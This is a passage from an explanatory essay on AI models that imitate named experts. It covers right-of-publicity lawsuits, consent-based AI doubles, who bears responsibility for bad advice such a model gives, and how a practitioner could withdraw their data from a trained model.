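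The suit rests mainly on the right of publicity, which limits the commercial use of a person's identity. In *Grammarly Suit Flags Right Of Publicity As Key AI Issue* (2026), the lawyer Nicholas Schneider distinguishes this right, which covers the use of a name, likeness, voice or professional reputation, from copyright, which covers the copying of creative work. New York's 1909 statute requires a business to get written consent before using a living person's name for advertising or trade. Protection varies widely between states. In a newspaper column quoted by FlowingData (2026), Angwin notes that some states protect only celebrities and others cover only advertising, and argues for a federal law.

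People who sell copies of others can face further claims. In *Lehrman v. Lovo, Inc* (2025), two people accuse a company of selling AI clones of their voices. They sued under consumer protection, trademark and copyright law and New York's civil rights law, and also alleged fraud and breach of contract.

Laws about names would not stop a hospital from training a model on a physician's case files and selling it as "Cardiology Assistant", without the physician's name. One commenter on the Language Log post argued that a business should be free to sell software that applies the rules in Strunk and White's style guide, because nobody owns a rule. The same argument would let anyone use a physician's methods. It is persuasive for methods the physician has published, since medicine depends on doctors copying one another's good ideas, but weaker for private files. Those files record thousands of individual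 decisions and contain information about patients, whose interests the physician cannot waive.

Removing the name also makes the model harder to question. Patients couldn't find out whose judgement they were getting, and the physician might never learn that the model had misrepresented it. The French ban on profiling judges has a similar drawback.

### AI doubles made with consent

The Straits Times describes several other experts who have built AI copies of themselves. Jeremy Allaire, chief executive of the financial technology company Circle, trained an AI agent on his interviews, writing and internal messages, and made it available to his more than 1,000 employees. People have about 100 conversations a day with Lennybot, the podcaster Lenny Rachitsky's copy. Greg Buzek, a retail analyst, charges US$30 a month for access to his.

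These doubles avoid the main complaint about Expert Review because the experts consented, but initial consent doesn't prevent every problem. Harvard's professor avatars draw on a body of the school's research as well as each professor's expertise, so a student may not know which advice the professor would endorse. The company Sensay plans to build AI versions of departing employees that their employers could consult after they leave. An employee might agree on their last day and regret it two years later, when the copy is giving former colleagues outdated advice or helping a competitor of their new employer.

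Some users also want contact with the practitioner. Lou Shipley, who teaches more than 500 Harvard students a year, offered his double for student meetings and found students wanted to see him instead. They may have wanted a recommendation, a personal connection or his attention, none of which a more faithful model would provide.

### Who answers for the advice

Angwin worries that a user who gets a bad grade after taking "her" advice will blame her. According to LegalReader, she told reporters that the suggestions under her name made sentences worse. She couldn't have prevented this, because she didn't know the tool existed. The company chose the names, wrote the product and took the money, so it is the obvious one to hold responsible for the advice. A disclaimer does little to change this when people trust the comment because of the name.

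It is less clear who is responsible for a model's mistakes when the practitioner agreed to it. Suppose a cardiologist licenses a model of their judgement to 100 clinics, and it sends a young woman home with an undiagnosed heart attack. If the cardiologist would have ordered a blood test, the model doesn't match their judgement, and the developer should be held responsible for selling it as if it did. If the cardiologist would also have sent her home, the model worked as intended and the mistake is the cardiologist's. But the cardiologist never examined her and had no chance to notice something was wrong. It seems fair to hold cardiologists responsible for mistakes in their models that they knew about and didn't report, but not for every decision in 100 clinics.

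The doctor who examined the patient remains responsible for her care. Seeing a famous expert's name on the screen makes it harder for the doctor to disagree with the software, but it adds nothing to what the doctor knows about the patient. Where software acts without anyone checking each decision, as In the Moment envisaged for some military uses, responsibility has to fall on whoever deployed it.

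A practitioner can't realistically review every answer. At 100 conversations a day, a 1% error rate would produce one piece of bad advice every day under Rachitsky's name. But a practitioner can agree in writing to a particular version, a list of uses and an expiry date, and insist on seeing complaints and a regular sample of answers. The developer should also publish how closely the model matches the practitioner on cases where experts disagree. Without that evidence, customers who pay for the practitioner's name have no reason to think they are getting the judgement that made it valuable.

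A practitioner also needs a way to withdraw. If each practitioner has a separate adapter, the developer can delete one without changing the others. Med-Shicheng uses one set of weights for all five doctors. If Dr Gu, who is alive, decided to withdraw, the team would have to retrain the model without her cases to be confident of removing her influence. Any clinic that had already downloaded the old version could keep using it.
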